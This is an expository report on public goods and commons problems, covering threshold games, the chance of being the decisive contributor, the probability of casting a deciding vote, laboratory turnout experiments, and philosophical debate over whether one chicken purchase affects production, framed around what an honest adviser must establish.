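# When one actor's restraint can decide the outcome: thresholds, decisiveness and honest advice in large public-goods problems

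## The problem one actor faces and the terms used

A public good, such as clean air or national defence, is something that everyone in a group enjoys whether or not they helped provide it. A commons is a resource that many actors can draw on, such as an open pasture or an ocean fishery. Holding back from a commons has the same structure as contributing to a public good, because one actor gives something up and the whole group benefits. In this report, a contribution is any act that helps the group but requires the actor to give something up, including restraint in using a commons. Ledyard (1993), in *Public Goods*, a survey of laboratory experiments, showed the equivalence by taking an experiment in which players drew on a common pool and rewriting its payoffs, by algebra alone, as those of a public-goods game.

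Groups often fail to supply such goods even when every member would be better off with them. The standard explanation is that one member can change little alone, so an accurate adviser in a large group will usually have to tell each member that they would lose more by contributing than they would gain. If every member acts on this, the good is not supplied.

### One actor among a thousand

Suppose that 1,000 actors share a commons. An actor who shows restraint gives up 1 unit and creates 5 units of benefit, which all 1,000 share equally. That actor gets back 0.005 and so loses 0.995, while the other 999 gain 4.995 in total. If all 1,000 show restraint, each receives 5 and gives up 1, for a net gain of 4. If nobody does, each gets 0.

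An actor loses the same amount by restraining whatever the others do. If 600 others restrain, an actor who takes receives 3, and an actor who joins them receives 3.005 minus the cost of 1, which is 2.005. The loss from restraint is again 0.995, as it would be with no others restraining or with 999. Game theorists call taking (or "defecting") a dominant strategy here, meaning that it gives an actor the highest payoff whatever the others choose. The same holds inside a coalition. If 300 actors restrain together, each nets 0.5, more than if everyone took, but any one of them who took instead would get 1.495.

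The general form is the linear public-goods game, which Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019), in *Public good provision by large groups*, set out as follows. Each of N actors starts with an endowment z and contributes some amount g. An actor's payoff is

(z − g) + α × (the sum of everyone's contributions),

where α is what each member receives for every unit that anyone contributes. The group has a problem when α is below 1, so that contributing loses money for the contributor, and N × α is above 1, so that it makes money for the group. In the example α is 0.005 and N × α is 5.

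In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) turned this reasoning into a general claim about groups. He began with firms in a competitive market. All of them would gain from a higher price, which requires lower output, but a firm that cut its own output would have less to sell at the same low price. Olson argued that a member of a large union or lobby is in the same position. He concluded that rational, self-interested people will not act for their common interest, even when they all agree on what it is, unless the group is quite small or something forces them to act or separately rewards them for it. His best evidence was taxation. Despite patriotism, no major state in modern history has funded itself through voluntary payments.

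Olson also considered the argument that a member should pay because others will otherwise stop paying too. He answered that in a large organisation, losing one subscriber doesn't noticeably add to anyone else's burden, so nobody reacts. This answer doesn't hold where others do watch and copy, and in those cases one actor's restraint is worth more than its direct effect.

Three years later, the ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the argument its best-known illustration in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). A herdsman considers adding one more animal to an open pasture. He would keep all the proceeds from selling it, a gain Hardin puts at nearly 1, but bear only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, because all the herdsmen share it. So he adds the animal, and then another, and every other herdsman does the same until the pasture fails. The same reasoning applies to pollution, where the polluter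 puts something into the commons instead of taking something out. His share of the harm costs him less than cleaning up his waste would.

Hardin's remedy was coercion that most of the people affected agree to, such as taxes and fines. An adviser can honestly recommend supporting such a rule, though Olson's argument applies to that recommendation too. Firms that want a protective tariff must pay for a campaign to get it, and each would rather the others paid. But *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that a person who votes on whether everyone must pay cannot free ride (enjoy the good while others bear its cost), because the choice is between providing the good for everyone or for no one.

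People contribute more than this theory predicts. In Ledyard's example of a simple experiment, four students receive $5 each and may put any part of it into a common fund, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. Each dollar contributed returns 50 cents to the giver, so a selfish player gives nothing. Contributions in such games typically reach 40% to 60% of the maximum. Weimann and colleagues tested groups of about 60 and 100 people with an α of only 0.02 or 0.04. In the first round, average contributions ranged from 26% to 39% of what people had, and by the tenth and last round they had fallen to between 3% and 8%. These results don't change what a purely self-interested actor should do in the linear game. But an adviser who assumes that everyone else is purely self-interested will forecast contributions badly, and forecasts matter a great deal once the game has a threshold.

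### When one choice can settle the outcome

Many goods are provided either in full or not at all. A petition, for example, fails unless it reaches the required number of signatures. The provision threshold, written k, is the number of contributions below which the group gets nothing. *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (2013) adds that, under the usual definition, contributions beyond the threshold do not increase the benefit.

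An actor is decisive, or pivotal, when the outcome would differ if that actor alone had chosen otherwise. With a threshold of k, this happens when exactly k − 1 of the others contribute. The cost of contributing is c, and b is the benefit that the contributor personally gets if the group reaches the threshold. *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty* (McBride, 2004) divides the possibilities into a lost cause, a pivotal case and a redundant one.

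| | Lost cause: fewer than k − 1 others contribute | Pivotal: exactly k − 1 others contribute | Redundant: k or more others contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from contributing | −c | b − c | b − c |
| Payoff from not contributing | 0 | 0 | b |
| Difference | −c | b − c | −c |

The contributor pays c in every column and gains b from the payment in only one. Averaged over the three possibilities, contributing is therefore worth the chance of being decisive times b, minus c. This gives the rule that the later sections use: a self-interested actor contributes when

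(chance of being decisive) × b > c.

Dividing both sides by b shows that the chance of being decisive must exceed the cost ratio c/b. If contributing costs 1 and the good is worth 5 to the actor, that chance must be greater than one in five. The linear game follows the same rule without the uncertainty. Each actor's contribution is certain to change the outcome, but the change is worth only 0.005 to that actor, which is less than the cost of 1.

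The rule assumes that the actor cares only about its own expected payoff, that it gets no refund if the effort fails, and that its choice does not alter anyone else's. It is more a standard for advice than a description of behaviour. McBride asked experimental subjects what they expected others to do and used their answers to work out how likely each thought they were to be decisive. Subjects contributed more when they thought they were more likely to be decisive, but they did not follow the rule closely.

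An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no single actor gains by changing its own choice. The linear game has one, in which everybody takes. A threshold game usually has several. Palfrey and Rosenthal, in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, found that exactly enough contributors is an equilibrium. It is easy to see why when b exceeds c: any of the k contributors who dropped out would lose the good, and any outsider who joined would pay for something already secured. But when k is 2 or more, an equilibrium also exists in which nobody contributes, since a lone contributor would be paying into a lost cause. The costs and benefits are identical in the two equilibria, and accurate advice to the same actor can be "contribute" in one and "don't" in the other. (Actors may also choose at random with set probabilities, which makes a mixed equilibrium.)

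### Four ways contributions can combine

The amount of a public good can be the sum of what individuals put in, as economists long assumed. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out two other practically important cases, in which the smallest or the largest individual effort sets the level for everyone. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrated all three with the defence of a city. If the city has one wall whose strength depends on the builders' combined work, their efforts add up. If attackers will come over the wall's lowest stretch, the smallest effort decides how safe the city is. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, the largest effort decides. Most of the cases to come give each actor a yes-or-no choice, for which it helps to separate four structures.

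In the additive, or linear, structure, each contribution improves the outcome slightly, as when drivers pay extra for cleaner cars. No single driver determines whether the air is clean or dirty, and a self-interested driver in a large city should not pay.

Sometimes one contribution is enough, so k = 1. For example, when a water main bursts at night, only one person needs to phone the utility, and a neighbour's call matters only if nobody else will make one. Game theorists call this situation the volunteer's dilemma.

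In other cases the group needs k contributions out of a possible N, where k is between 1 and N. In McBride's example, residents of a street want a traffic signal, and City Hall will act once it receives enough separate requests. A resident's request may leave the total short of that number, arrive after it has been reached, or be the one that reaches it. In practice, the resident may not know how many requests are needed.

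Finally, the good may require everyone, so that k = N. David Hume's eighteenth-century example was two neighbours who agree to drain a meadow they own in common, each knowing that the project will fail if he does not do his part. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, describe this as an assurance problem. Universal contribution is an equilibrium, so the obstacle is each actor's lack of confidence in the rest. Two neighbours can easily gain that confidence, but Hume thought agreement among a thousand people practically impossible. The decision rule helps explain why. Suppose that the good now requires all of the thousand actors from before, with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5. If each of the others will contribute with probability 0.99, independently of the rest, the chance that all 999 do so is about 0.00004, far below the one in five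 needed under the rule. A self-interested actor should contribute only if each of the others is at least about 99.84% likely to do so.

The structure also affects how far a group falls short when its members act separately. Hirshleifer found that, compared with the case where efforts add up, the shortfall is smaller when the smallest effort sets the level and larger when the largest does. When the smallest effort sets the level, nobody can rely on others to make up for his own lack of effort. In Varian's model, the actor with the lowest benefit relative to cost then sets the level for everyone. When efforts add up, the actor with the highest benefit relative to cost does all the work and the others do none.

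### What an adviser has to establish

The principal is the person or organisation that the adviser serves. Honest advice is an accurate statement of what the principal's own choice is likely to change, with a recommendation that serves the principal's aims. In the thousand-actor commons, an adviser can truthfully say that everyone would gain 4 if everyone showed restraint, but it would be false to tell one herdsman that his restraint will save the pasture. Before recommending anything, the adviser needs to answer four questions, in this order.

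1. What is the structure? The adviser needs to know whether contributions add up or face a threshold, and if they face one, roughly where it lies. A cost of 1 and a benefit of 5 settle nothing until this is clear.
2. What will the others do? A self-interested principal in the linear game can ignore the question. With a threshold, the answer determines the chance of being decisive.
3. Whose benefit counts? A herdsman who cares only about his own income should take. One who gives everyone's gains the same weight as his own should restrain, because a cost of 1 buys benefits of 5.
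4. Who moves when? An actor who can see that the group is one contribution short knows that it is decisive and has no need to estimate anything.

The question arises for AI systems because they advise a great many people and firms, each on its own behalf, so the same accurate advice to take from a commons could reach most of its users at once. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to keep people in control of their economies, cultures and states, because those who resist the pressure to replace human work and judgement eventually lose out to those who do not. Whether capable AI advisers would help people prevent this is disputed.

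## Estimating the chance of being decisive: the example of voting

Elections are the best-studied case of a threshold problem in a large group. A candidate needs one more vote than the rival, and votes beyond that do not change who takes office. Voting is also a burden, if only because it takes time. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs treated the citizen as someone who weighs this burden against the value of their preferred party winning, multiplied by the chance that their vote decides the election. In a large electorate that chance is so small that even a minor burden should keep a self-interested citizen at home, yet millions of people vote, which political scientists call the paradox of voting.

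### The duty term

Riker and Ordeshook (1968), in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, worried less about what the paradox implied for democracy than about what it implied for the theory. Theorists had set out to explain political behaviour as rational choice, and had ended by calling the most basic political act irrational. Riker and Ordeshook responded by adding a term to the calculation. A citizen votes when

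pB − C + D > 0,

where p is the chance of being decisive, B is the benefit to the citizen if the preferred candidate wins, C is the cost of voting, and D is whatever the citizen gets from the act itself, such as the satisfaction of having done a duty. Without D, this is the rule already given, that p must exceed the cost ratio. Suppose that voting costs someone the equivalent of $10. If p is one in a million, victory would have to be worth more than $10 million to that person. But if doing one's duty is worth $11, the person should vote even when p is zero.

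Critics objected that no turnout figure could count against the theory, because its defenders can always assume that D was large enough for people who voted and too small for those who stayed home. For this reason, Blais, Pilet and colleagues (2014) left duty out of their test in *To vote or to abstain?* and counted only benefits that depended on the result. The objection is weaker if researchers measure duty separately, by asking people about it. Achen reports in *Taking Civic Duty Seriously* that in most surveys a large majority of Americans say they have a duty to vote. About half of those who stayed home at a given election say so too, so a sense of duty is distinct from the act of voting.

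Duty doesn't affect whether the vote will change the result, though. A principal who would feel guilty about staying home has a reason to vote, and an adviser can say so but still has to estimate p accurately.

### Three ways to compute p

Suppose a million other people will vote in a two-candidate election and a voter's side needs 500,001 votes to win. The voter is decisive if exactly 500,000 of the others vote for that side. The chance of this depends greatly on how the others are assumed to vote. If a coin toss settles ties, the decisive vote raises the chance of winning from a half to one, rather than from zero to one, so it has half the effect. The figures below ignore this.

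| Assumption about the million others | Chance of an exact tie | Benefit needed to justify a $10 cost |
|---|---|---|
| Each chooses by tossing a fair coin | About 1 in 1,250 | $12,500 |
| Each independently backs the leading candidate with probability 51% | About 10⁻⁹⁰ | About $10⁹¹ |
| Support is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100% | About 1 in 1 million | $10 million |

If each of n voters decides by tossing a fair coin, the chance of a tie is approximately √(2/(πn)). This chance falls only with the square root of n, so a tie is ten times less likely in an electorate a hundred times larger. The chance is high because a million coin tosses nearly always give a total within about 1,000 of 500,000 heads, and a tie is the most likely of those totals.

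If each voter's probability shifts to 51%, the expected total rises to 510,000, but the actual total will still almost always fall within about 1,000 votes of it. A tie would now require the total to fall 10,000 votes short, which is 20 standard deviations. In the formula, the shift multiplies the fair-coin answer by (4 × 0.51 × 0.49) raised to the power of 500,000, or about 10⁻⁸⁷.

In the last row of the table, the level of support is unknown. If every level is equally likely, so is every total from 0 to 1,000,000, and only one of those 1,000,001 totals is a tie. Here p shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

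This last approach is the sound one, although 3% support is not really as likely as 50%. The other two calculations assume that the forecaster knows each voter's probability exactly, which no poll can establish, and changing that probability by one percentage point changes the answer by 87 orders of magnitude. Voters also hear the same news about the economy and the candidates, so a forecast that is wrong about one voter is probably wrong about many others in the same direction, and the errors do not cancel out. Fischer (1999), in *The Probability of Being Decisive*, traced the mistake to a method that John Banzhaf published in 1968, which assumes that voters know in advance how many people will support each candidate. I. J. Good and L. S. Mayer gave the correct formulation in 1975, but according to Fischer other researchers ignored it and then forgot it. Chamberlain and Rothschild (1981),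 in *A note on the probability of casting a decisive vote*, also derived the 1/n result.

The general version replaces "equally likely" with whatever the forecaster actually believes. Draw a curve showing how probable each level of support is, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a total area of 1 under it. In a large electorate,

p ≈ (height of the curve at 50%) ÷ n.

Only the curve's height at 50% matters, because a tie is practically impossible unless underlying support is within a fraction of a percentage point of 50%. The flat curve has a height of 1, so p is one in a million. If a forecaster instead uses a bell curve centred on 51%, with a standard error of three percentage points, the height at 50% is about 12.6 and p is about 1 in 80,000. The same 51% forecast produced 10⁻⁹⁰ only because that calculation treated it as certain. With an expected 60% and the same standard error, p falls to about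 1 in 19 million.

A principal may have no such curve and only a rough idea of who will win. In *Casting the Decisive Vote*, Toby Ord derived a minimum for p from the number of voters and the underdog's chance of winning, assuming only that the curve has one peak. If the underdog has a 10% chance, the area under the curve across the underdog's half of the scale is 0.1. That half is 0.5 wide, so the curve's average height there is 0.2. If the peak is on the favourite's side, the curve can only fall from the 50% mark into the underdog's half, so its height at the mark must be at least 0.2. (If the peak is on the underdog's side, the same argument applied to the favourite's half gives a higher minimum.) So p is at least 0.2/n, or one in five million with a million voters. A 10% chance for the underdog is therefore incompatible with a p of 10⁻⁹⁰. The argument also works for a two-thirds majority,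 with the height taken at two-thirds.

In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) estimated the chance that one vote would decide the 2008 US presidential election. Candidates win electoral votes state by state, so a vote is decisive only if its state is tied and the winner needs that state. A week before the election, Gelman and colleagues used state forecasts based on the latest polls to estimate the chance that each state would be necessary for victory, then multiplied this by the chance of a tie in that state if it was necessary. A single vote had about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the presidency in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, and a 1 in 60 million chance on average across the country. About 131 million people voted that year, so the average was roughly twice 1/n.

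At those odds, a voter who faces a $10 cost would need a personal stake of $100 million in the four states and $600 million on average. An honest adviser therefore has to tell nearly every voter that self-interest alone does not justify voting. Benefits to other people can justify it, because their total grows with n while p shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as Ord notes in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024).

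### When everyone gets the same advice

So far we have assumed that the number of other voters is fixed. But if an adviser tells all of them that p is tiny and they stay home, p rises. If only one citizen votes, that citizen decides the election.

How much this feedback matters depends on the stakes. Suppose that a million citizens all face the same cost of voting, that each values victory at 200,000 times that cost, and that every level of support is equally likely. If everyone votes, p is one in a million, below the required 1 in 200,000, so voting is not worth the cost for any of them. As people drop out, p rises, and it reaches 1 in 200,000 when about 200,000 voters are left. A turnout of about 20% is therefore roughly an equilibrium. With more ordinary stakes, such as a benefit of only five times the cost, p does not reach the required one in five until only about five people are still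 voting.

In *A strategic calculus of voting*, Palfrey and Rosenthal (1983) found equilibria with high turnout even when voting cost nearly 37% of the benefit from winning and one side was much larger than the other. Turnout in these equilibria is about twice the size of the minority. In effect, only about as many people vote on the larger side as on the smaller one, which keeps the contest close. They also found that the many equilibria in large electorates appear to reduce to this type and one with almost no turnout.

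The high-turnout type of equilibrium requires voters to know a great deal about each other. In *Voter Participation and Strategic Uncertainty*, Palfrey and Rosenthal (1985) made voters unsure of other people's preferences and costs. In a large electorate, only those whose net cost of voting was negligible or negative then voted. A citizen with a strong sense of duty has a negative net cost, so the model again relies on D to explain turnout.

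Myatt (2015), in *A Theory of Voter Turnout*, reached a more favourable result by making voters uncertain about the candidates' overall popularity, the same kind of uncertainty that makes p shrink only in proportion to 1/n. His model has a single equilibrium, with substantial turnout under conditions he considers reasonable, and supporters of the apparent underdog vote at a higher rate. But his voters still compare pB with C, so in a very large electorate they vote only if the stakes are very large.

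### Tests in the laboratory

Experimenters can set the costs and benefits of voting, which nobody can do in a real election. Levine and Palfrey (2007), in *The Paradox of Voter Participation?*, ran elections with 3 to 51 voters. Kuo and Wang (2013), in *The Use of Strategy Methods in Experimental Pivotal-Voting Game*, repeated the nine-voter version with 108 students in Taiwan. The nine players were split into teams of four and five for a close race, or three and six for a landslide. Each member of the winning team received 105 points, and each member of the losing team received 5. If the teams tied, everyone received 55. Before each election, the computer randomly assigned each player a private cost of voting between 0 and 55.

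A vote that makes or breaks a tie is worth 50 points in this game. A self-interested player should therefore vote whenever 50 times the chance of being decisive exceeds the cost. In equilibrium, players vote if their cost is at most 21 to 25 points, depending on their team, which implies a 41% to 51% chance of being decisive.

Levine and Palfrey found that, as the theory implies, turnout fell as the electorate grew, rose when the race was close, and was higher on the smaller team. The levels of turnout fitted the theory less well, being lower than predicted in small electorates and higher than predicted in large ones. Kuo and Wang found higher turnout than predicted even with nine voters. In their close race, 59% of the smaller team voted, against 46% in equilibrium, and 52% of the larger team did, against 45%. Their players also changed their behaviour markedly in response to earlier rounds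 in which one vote could have made the difference.

Blais and colleagues came to a much harsher verdict. They ran elections with groups of 21 people in Brussels and Montreal, and used the words "vote", "election" and "parties", which earlier experimenters had avoided. Each participant had a position between 0 and 20, and the two parties stood at 5 and 15. Participants earned 16 points minus their distance from the winning party's position, and paid 1 point if they voted. For someone at position 5 or below, a win by the closer party was worth 10 extra points. A vote that made or broke a tie raised that party's chance of winning by 50 percentage points, so it was worth 5 points. Such a person should therefore have voted only if the chance of making or breaking a tie was above one in five.

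In a second version, which resembles the additive structure, the result was the average of the two parties' positions, weighted by their votes. With ten votes on each side, one more vote would have moved the result by about a quarter of a point and cost the voter 1 point. Equilibrium turnout in this version was below 30%, while in the winner-takes-all version the most plausible equilibria had at least 18 of the 21 voting. Observed turnout did not match these predictions. Most of the decisions that broke the rule were votes by people who should have abstained, and more time to learn did not help.

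The two sets of results are compatible, because people can respond to their chance of being decisive and still vote far too often. Levine and Palfrey mainly tested whether turnout changes in the right direction when p changes, while Blais and colleagues mainly tested whether each person made the right choice. The election vocabulary may also have brought a sense of duty into the laboratory, which is partly why Blais and colleagues chose it. Both experiments had so few voters that p was far larger than in a national election, which, as Blais and colleagues acknowledge, makes it easier for the theory to succeed.

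### Telling voters their odds

If voters relied on pB − C, accurate information about p should lead many of them not to vote. Blais and Robert Young had tested something close to this during the 1993 Canadian federal election. Students in five university classes heard a ten-minute presentation on the rational model of voting and the paradox that so many people vote anyway, while five other classes served as a control group. Turnout was seven percentage points lower among the students who heard the presentation.

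However, most of the drop came from a weaker sense of duty rather than a revised estimate of p, although the presentation had not mentioned duty. Hearing voting described in terms of costs and benefits apparently led some students to reconsider whether they had a duty to vote. Looking back in 2014, Blais and colleagues thought it unclear whether rational considerations had caused the effect. The study also covered only ten classes, and hearing a professor's lecture is not much like getting a figure from an adviser.

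*One in a Million* (Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people are more likely to vote when they expect a close election. During the 2010 US elections for state governors, the researchers asked people how close they expected the race to be, showed them a poll indicating either a close race or a comfortable lead, and asked again. People revised their beliefs in the direction of the poll, though they overestimated the chance of a very close result. Their beliefs about closeness had no effect on whether they voted. A much larger randomised trial in 2014 also found little relationship between poll information and turnout. Gerber and colleagues caution that the strength of this evidence depends on assumptions about how far the polls changed beliefs.

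By contrast, Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024), in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*, reported that their messages raised turnout. They criticised earlier field experiments for comparing a message that stressed closeness with one that did not, because the wording of an appeal can encourage people to vote whatever they believe about the race. The increase in turnout still doesn't show that voters calculate p, because a close race can also make an election seem more important.

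Many people vote without considering their chance of deciding the outcome (p), even when it is substantial. Achen cites Henry Farber's finding on elections in which workers decide whether to have a union. Some of these elections have so few voters that p is substantial, yet 80% of the voters ignore it and just vote.

Together, these studies suggest that an accurate figure for p would not reduce turnout much by itself. But Blais and Young's result suggests that an adviser who presents a decision only as a comparison of pB with C may weaken a principal's other reasons for acting, even without saying anything false about them.

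### From elections to other thresholds

To apply the same method, an adviser should forecast how many others will contribute, state the uncertainty honestly, and find the probability that exactly k − 1 will. A single best guess is not enough, because it can put p, the chance of being decisive, at nearly zero or far too high. In the group of a thousand actors with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, suppose the forecast centres exactly on k − 1 but has a standard error of 30 contributors. The chance of being decisive is then only about 1 in 75. For it to reach one in five, where the expected benefit equals the cost, the standard error would have to be about two. This is why contributing is so hard to justify by self-interest in a large group whose members act separately, even when the outcome is in doubt.

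Widespread advice not to contribute affects elections differently from most public goods. In an election, the number of votes needed to win falls as people stay home, so advice to abstain becomes less accurate as more people follow it. Most public goods have a threshold that does not fall. If a fishery needs 600 of its 1,000 boats to hold back, and advisers tell every owner that one boat makes no difference, the number holding back may drop from just under 600 to 100. One more boat's restraint is then useless, partly because owners followed the advice. An adviser with many principals therefore needs to forecast what the other principals will do after receiving similar advice.

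Elections are also unusually simple, because the law fixes the threshold, everyone knows it, and a secret ballot keeps voters from reacting to each other's choices. In a commons, the threshold may be unknown and actors can often watch one another. High turnout is weak evidence that people will limit their use of a commons when p is tiny. Voting takes perhaps an hour and most people regard it as a duty, whereas a fishing company that holds back may lose a season's income and feel no comparable obligation.

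## Counting the benefit to everyone else

The rule that the chance of being decisive must exceed c/b counts only the principal's own gain. But most of the benefit of a public good goes to other people, and a principal who cares about them can reach the opposite conclusion from the same facts.

Suppose a good is worth 10 to each of a million people, contributing costs 1, and a contributor has a one in a million chance of being decisive. The contributor's own expected gain, meaning the gain multiplied by its probability, is 0.00001, so a self-interested actor should keep the money. But a decisive contribution gives a million people 10 each, or 10 million in total, and a one in a million chance of that is worth 10. For someone who counts everyone's gains equally, contributing is worth ten times what it costs.

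Many principals fall between these two. If a principal gives a stranger's gain a fraction w of the weight they give their own, the expected benefit here is about 10 × w, so contributing is worthwhile once w exceeds a tenth. In the earlier commons with a thousand actors, w must exceed about a fifth.

In *Correspondence*, a letter to a philosophy journal, Parfit (1981) used this reasoning against writers who held that a utilitarian, who tries to produce the greatest total benefit, should ignore tiny chances. He started from an estimate that one vote had a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a US presidential election. The country then had 200 million people, so the expected total benefit of voting for the better candidate was twice the average benefit to each American if that candidate won. Voting was therefore worthwhile if that average was more than half the burden of voting, and Parfit thought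 one would have to be "pretty cynical" to doubt that it was.

Parfit included ignoring small chances among the errors in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (1984), a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*. Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan later made an empirical case that people can rationally vote for the sake of others, in *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007). Barnett, who also defends voting to change the outcome, cites their article as an exception to a scholarly consensus that the chance of casting the deciding vote gives nobody a good reason to vote.

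### A shop that orders in batches of 25

Unlike an election, many collective harms have a series of thresholds, and for these the calculation may not require an estimate of p. Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) gave the fullest version of this argument. It addressed a problem for consequentialism, the view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong. If many people buy factory-farmed chicken, many chickens suffer, yet each buyer can apparently say that one purchase made no difference. Kagan assumed that a chicken suffers more than the buyer enjoys the meal.

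He imagined a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever 25 have sold. If a light at the counter turned yellow after the 24th sale from each crate and was otherwise green, a customer who saw green could buy a chicken knowing that it would not change the butcher's order. A customer who saw yellow would know that buying one meant 25 more chickens raised and killed. Real shops have no such light, so the customer knows only that a purchase has a 1 in 25 chance of adding 25 chickens to the order. The expected effect is one chicken, the same as if the butcher ordered a replacement after every sale.

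Kagan then corrected a simplification in this story. Suppose that 67 people buy a chicken that day, so the butcher orders two crates. The 50th buyer triggered the second order, but if they had walked past, the next customer would have triggered it instead, so none of the 67 was decisive. If exactly 50 people had bought chickens, all 50 would have been decisive, since any one of them could have prevented the second order by staying away. A customer is therefore decisive only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, and a customer with no special information should put the chance of that at 1 in 25.

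The customer doesn't need to know the batch size to work out the expected effect of a purchase. A butcher who repeatedly ordered more than he sold would be left with rotting stock, and one who ordered less would run out. So if it takes about T sales to trigger an order, the order will be for about T chickens. A 1 in T chance of adding T chickens is an expected increase of one chicken, whatever T is. On average, then, a series of thresholds gives the same result as the additive structure.

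Kagan's own exception shows how much depends on what the customer doesn't know. If a customer had proof that orders go out at multiples of 25 and that exactly 66 other people would buy a chicken that day, buying one would have no expected effect on chickens. Kagan accepted that a consequentialist would then have no objection to the purchase unless it influenced other people.

### When the actor is far from any trigger

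*The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson, 2018) argues that this exception is closer to the normal case. In its example, Richard prints 20,000 T-shirts every month. He has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000 of them, and he sells the rest to a neighbour as fuel. If he ever sells more than 18,000 in a month, he will print 25,000 the next month. One purchase could therefore cause 5,000 extra shirts to be printed, but its expected effect would be one shirt only if the chance of that were 1 in 5,000.

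It is far below that. If monthly sales follow a bell curve centred on 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, the chance that other customers buy exactly 18,000 is about 1 in 80 billion, and the expected effect of one more purchase is 0.00000006 of a shirt. As with elections, a bell curve is unreliable so far from its centre. But even if the forecaster allows a 1% chance spread evenly over sales from 0 to 40,000, the expected effect rises only to about 0.001 of a shirt.

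Budolfson thought real supply chains resemble Richard's business. Wholesalers and supermarkets always have some meat that passes its date and goes to make dog food, and this slack can absorb a small change in sales before it reaches a farm. Even if one purchase raised the price of cattle by a cent, ranchers would hardly change the size of their herds. Julia Nefsky had made a related objection in her 2011 reply to Kagan, which *Counting Your Chickens* (Isaacs, Lerner and Russell, 2022) quotes. She wrote that a farm probably produces as much as its space and finances allow, and that if one butcher orders less, the distributor may look for another customer.

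Hedden replied in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* that slack moves the triggers further apart without removing them. A purchase is then less likely to reach a trigger, but the change in production if it does should usually be larger. Buyers could know they were far from a trigger only if they knew where the triggers were and how much everyone else would buy. Budolfson supplies both facts in Richard's case, but Hedden doubted that even industry experts could roughly locate the triggers in the world chicken market. He added that a slightly lower profit this year can affect whether a rancher invests next year, even if this year's herd stays the same.

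Isaacs and colleagues distinguished slack from insensitivity to changes in demand. A grocer who orders a thousand more chickens than he expects to sell, and throws away the leftovers, wastes far more than one who orders exactly as many as he expects to sell, but both change their orders by the same amount when sales change. Economists can also observe that large changes in demand do change production, which counts against the claim that small signals get lost on the way to the farm. If only one in ten changes in a shop's orders reached the wholesaler, and one in ten of the wholesaler's reached the farm, the expected effect of one purchase would fall to a hundredth, but so would the effect of a million purchases.

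Isaacs and colleagues cite an estimate that farms raise about 0.76 more chickens for each extra chicken that people buy. (The figure is below 1 because higher demand raises the price, which leads other customers to buy less.) The estimate is for large changes in demand. To apply it to a single purchase, they suppose that a well-informed shopper expects Americans to eat 9.6 billion chickens in a year, with a standard deviation of 10 million. This shopper has almost no idea where the total will fall within any given range of a million. One purchase must then add at least 0.68 chickens on average, whatever the pattern of triggers inside that range, provided that extra purchases never reduce production and that a million of them never add more than two million chickens.

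Isaacs and colleagues accept that most of Nefsky's farms would absorb a small fall in price. The farms that respond are the least profitable, which are already close to shutting down. A purchase will very rarely affect how long one of them stays open, but a single day of operation can mean a day of suffering for 40,000 birds.

On chicken, the replies are more convincing than the objection because they rest on measured responses to demand and a realistic assumption about how little shoppers know. Hedden concedes to Budolfson that the expected effect doesn't always equal the average, as do Isaacs and colleagues, but the two rarely need to match exactly. Isaacs and colleagues examined another philosopher's example, a restaurant chain whose sales had stayed between the same two triggers every month for ten years. They calculated that buying a chicken's worth of sandwiches there still added more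 than 0.08 chickens in expectation. That is enough to rule out the purchase if the harm to a chicken is over 12 times the benefit to the people who eat it.

### How much uncertainty averaging needs

Averaging works when the actor is about equally likely to be at any distance from the nearest trigger. For example, the table shows the expected number of chickens that one purchase adds to the order in Kagan's shop, assuming that a customer's forecast of the other sales that day follows a bell curve.

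| Standard error of the forecast | Forecast centres on a trigger | Forecast centres midway between triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 chickens (half a batch) | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 6.25 chickens (a quarter of a batch) | 1.60 | 0.43 |
| 2.5 chickens (a tenth of a batch) | 3.99 | 0.00003 |

If the sales forecast has a standard error of half a batch or more, the expected effect is about one chicken, almost regardless of where the forecast centres. If the standard error is only a tenth of a batch, the expected effect can be as high as four chickens or practically none, depending on where the forecast centres. Uncertainty about where the triggers are also moves the result towards the average, just as uncertainty about sales does.

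Hedden points out in a footnote that uncertainty about both the triggers and the demand is not quite enough. A producer might deliberately keep the triggers away from expected demand, as Richard seems to. A customer who knew about this policy should still expect to be far from a trigger, even without knowing the triggers or the demand.

A good with only one threshold is a harder case, because the uncertainty has to stretch across the whole range of possible contributions. The earlier fishery needs 600 of its 1,000 boats to hold back. Suppose the fishery is worth 5 to each owner and holding back costs 1. If an owner thinks that any number of the others from 0 to 999 is equally likely to hold back, p is one in a thousand. The expected gain from holding back is then 0.005 for the owner and 5 for the whole group, the same as in the additive commons. But if the owner has good evidence that only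 about 100 others will hold back, p is practically zero, and holding back isn't worthwhile even when the benefit to all thousand owners is counted.

Elections also have a single threshold, and voters can estimate from polls roughly how far they are from it. With the earlier forecast of 60% support among a million voters, p was about 1 in 19 million. If victory is worth 10 to each of a million people, the total expected gain from one vote is only about 0.5. If voting costs 1, even a voter who counts everyone equally should stay at home, though the favourite would lose if every supporter did the same.

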